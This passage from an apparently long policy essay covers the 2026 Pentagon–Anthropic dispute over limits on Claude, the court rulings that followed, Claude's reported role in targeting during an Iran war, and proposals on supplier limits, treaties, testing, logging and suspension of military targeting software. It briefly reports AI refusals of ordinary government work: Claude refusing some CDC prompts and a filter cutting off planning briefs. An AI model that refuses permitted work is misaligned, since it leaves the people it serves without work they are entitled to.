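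Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security, an inconsistency that the California court later held against the government. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

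The war with Iran began the next day, during Claude's phase-out period. Claude reportedly helped generate and rank targets in the first 24 hours, so the department was relying on a model from a company it had just declared a risk.

Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused a statute aimed at sabotage by adversaries. By then the government had backed away from its theory of a hidden back door. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a deployed model. The government's remaining claim was that the department could no longer trust the company. The court also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

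A separate designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington. The court refused in April to suspend the designation, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply chain risk.

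Katsas's worry is reasonable, but the two disputed clauses are a poor example of it, because a contract can't switch off a model that the supplier has no access to. Training and filters can make a model refuse. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a filter on a later Claude model cut off planning briefs in a published test. The California court found that the monitoring safeguard on the government version cannot intervene, but that version could still refuse because of its training, whatever the contract says.

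On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November. The Pentagon has been replacing Claude, and Vincent reported in September that the migration was close to complete (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

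### Whether suppliers should set limits

Neither of Anthropic's limits covered the way US forces reportedly used Claude in Iran. A model that lists and ranks targets is not conducting autonomous warfare if an officer approves each strike. Amodei also said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. A supplier would have needed a third limit to restrict targeting advice, and no such limit was in dispute.

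OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The published terms allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would not support mass domestic surveillance. It said it would keep the models on its own cloud, run its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safety software "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was writing about a competitor that had just won the work.

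OpenAI's arrangement gives the supplier more technical control than Anthropic had, because a company that runs the model can see whether its safeguards work. The weapons clause is less demanding than it sounds, because it applies where existing rules require human control, and Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgement. The directive also largely excludes software that makes recommendations, so the clause doesn't restrict targeting advice.

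The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know how their products fail. Aircraft manufacturers publish maximum speeds, and no air force regards this as interference. A developer may similarly know that its model confuses two kinds of vehicle or invents sources when a question is too broad. If tests don't support a use, the developer should be able to say so and decline to sell the model for it.

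Contracts are a poor way to set lasting rules, though. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, so it could hardly have detected a breach. A government can also switch to a supplier with looser terms, and Hegseth told Anthropic there were many to choose from. If each company set its own limits, the rules for bombing would depend on who won the latest contract. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and a company's idea of acceptable risk may change with its revenue.

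Suppliers should therefore disclose what their tests show and decide which uses they will sell their models for, but they should not approve individual operations. Rules that ought to apply to every model belong in legislation. The Pentagon can reasonably end a contract if it dislikes the terms. Punishing the company further harms safety, because it gives the next supplier that finds a dangerous weakness in its model a reason to keep quiet about it.

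### Agreements between states

The best-known international talks concern autonomous weapons, which expert delegations have discussed since 2017 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among those opposed. The talks' draft definitions describe a weapon that selects and engages a target without human intervention. Even a strict treaty based on them would not restrict Maven as long as an officer approved each strike.

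In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI that explicitly covers decision-support systems. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They say they will give senior officials oversight of high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, keep the ability to switch them off, and train users to resist automation bias. An early version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the later one omitted this. The declaration isn't legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

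The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, have addressed similar issues since 2023. China joined the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague, but did not endorse the more specific blueprint agreed in Seoul in 2024, which includes human control over nuclear decisions. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and the United States and China were not among them. Support from the two largest military powers was shrinking shortly before the start of the first large campaign with a language model in its targeting system.

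A binding treaty on decision support would also be very hard to verify, because inspectors can't tell from outside a headquarters whether a person or a model ranked its target list. An existing treaty, Additional Protocol I, might already cover the software. It requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them, but lawyers disagree about whether a program that nominates targets counts as a means or method. A state that decided it did could start reviewing such programs immediately and ask its allies to do the same, which might achieve more for coalition operations than another summit.

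### Testing, records and incident reports

According to the California court, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They used prompts that mimic real tasks and compared the model's answers with human responses. The Pentagon may therefore have some of the comparisons between software and staff that outside researchers lack. It could publish the scores and keep the prompts secret.

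S. 4697 would add tests with realistic civilian activity and adversaries who adapt. But under the bill, testers only "may" check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation. That check should be compulsory, because the case for wide use rests on human review. It also needs staff, and the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the proposed budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, in the same year that the Senate committee wants to give the office more work. Without enough testers, the requirement would either delay useful tools or become a formality.

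Records are easier to require, but the wording needs care. Both the Senate committee and S. 4697 call for a record of the system's "logic". Ordinary software that ranks aircraft by distance and fuel has logic that an engineer can print out. A language model's stated reasons may be made up, yet storing them would satisfy a loose reading of the rule. Investigators would learn more from the exact text the model received, the version and settings in use, the answer it gave and what the officer did next. They could then run the question again, change one report and see whether the recommendation changes. The log has to cover refusals as well as approved strikes.

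The Senate committee's proposed incident repository would include near misses, which may be more instructive than disasters because there are more of them. If an officer notices that a barracks nominated as a target is now a school, other headquarters using the same software or database may have the same fault. Commercial aviation has a precedent. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use them to penalise people who report accidental mistakes. A military version would need similar protection, because few officers will report that they nearly bombed a school if the report goes into their personnel file.

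### Suspension after a grave error

The American military already suspends the use of equipment that kills its own people. It grounded its entire V-22 Osprey fleet for about three months after one crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight airmen. No comparable rule applies when targeting software contributes to civilian deaths.

S. 4697 contains a suspension rule of a kind, but it depends on an attestation by the secretary. The act would take effect 180 days after becoming law, and the secretary would then have another 180 days to review the covered systems already in use. If the secretary could not attest that a system complied, its use would have to stop immediately. But the same paragraph also calls for any justification for "continued use of the system pending remediation", which seems to assume that use might continue. The secretary would also decide whether a system complies,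 even when he or she wants to keep it.

Brian Hudson's civilian stop rule would instead suspend software after grave civilian harm. In a large campaign, such harm can be likely even when the software reduces mistakes. Suppose that targeting staff without AI would hit a school or hospital by mistake once in every 5,000 strikes, and that good software would halve the rate to one in 10,000. Over 13,000 strikes, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 93% with staff alone and about 73% with the software. The rule would therefore usually suspend software that was saving lives. A suspension makes sense to allow time to find out what went wrong, but it shouldn't count as proof that the software is worse than the people it replaced.

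Deciding what to suspend is even harder. If Central Command had switched off Maven after Minab, its officers would still have had the database that listed the school as a military target. They might have kept choosing targets from the same records by hand, without the software's alerts about old intelligence. A more useful order would have stopped strikes on fixed sites whose use nobody had recently confirmed, whichever tool was used to propose them. Warnings and searches for civilians should stay on during any suspension.

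A workable rule would require credible evidence to trigger a pause, such as satellite images or verified video of a hit on a protected site. An enemy's claim alone should not be enough, or the enemy could easily halt a campaign with false reports. The pause could last a few days for most targets, and launchers about to fire would be exempt. Someone outside the command that ordered the strike should decide when to lift the pause, because a commander who could waive it alone would face the same pressure to hurry that staff reportedly faced before Minab. If the secretary of defense could override the pause, any override should be in writing and go to Congress within days.
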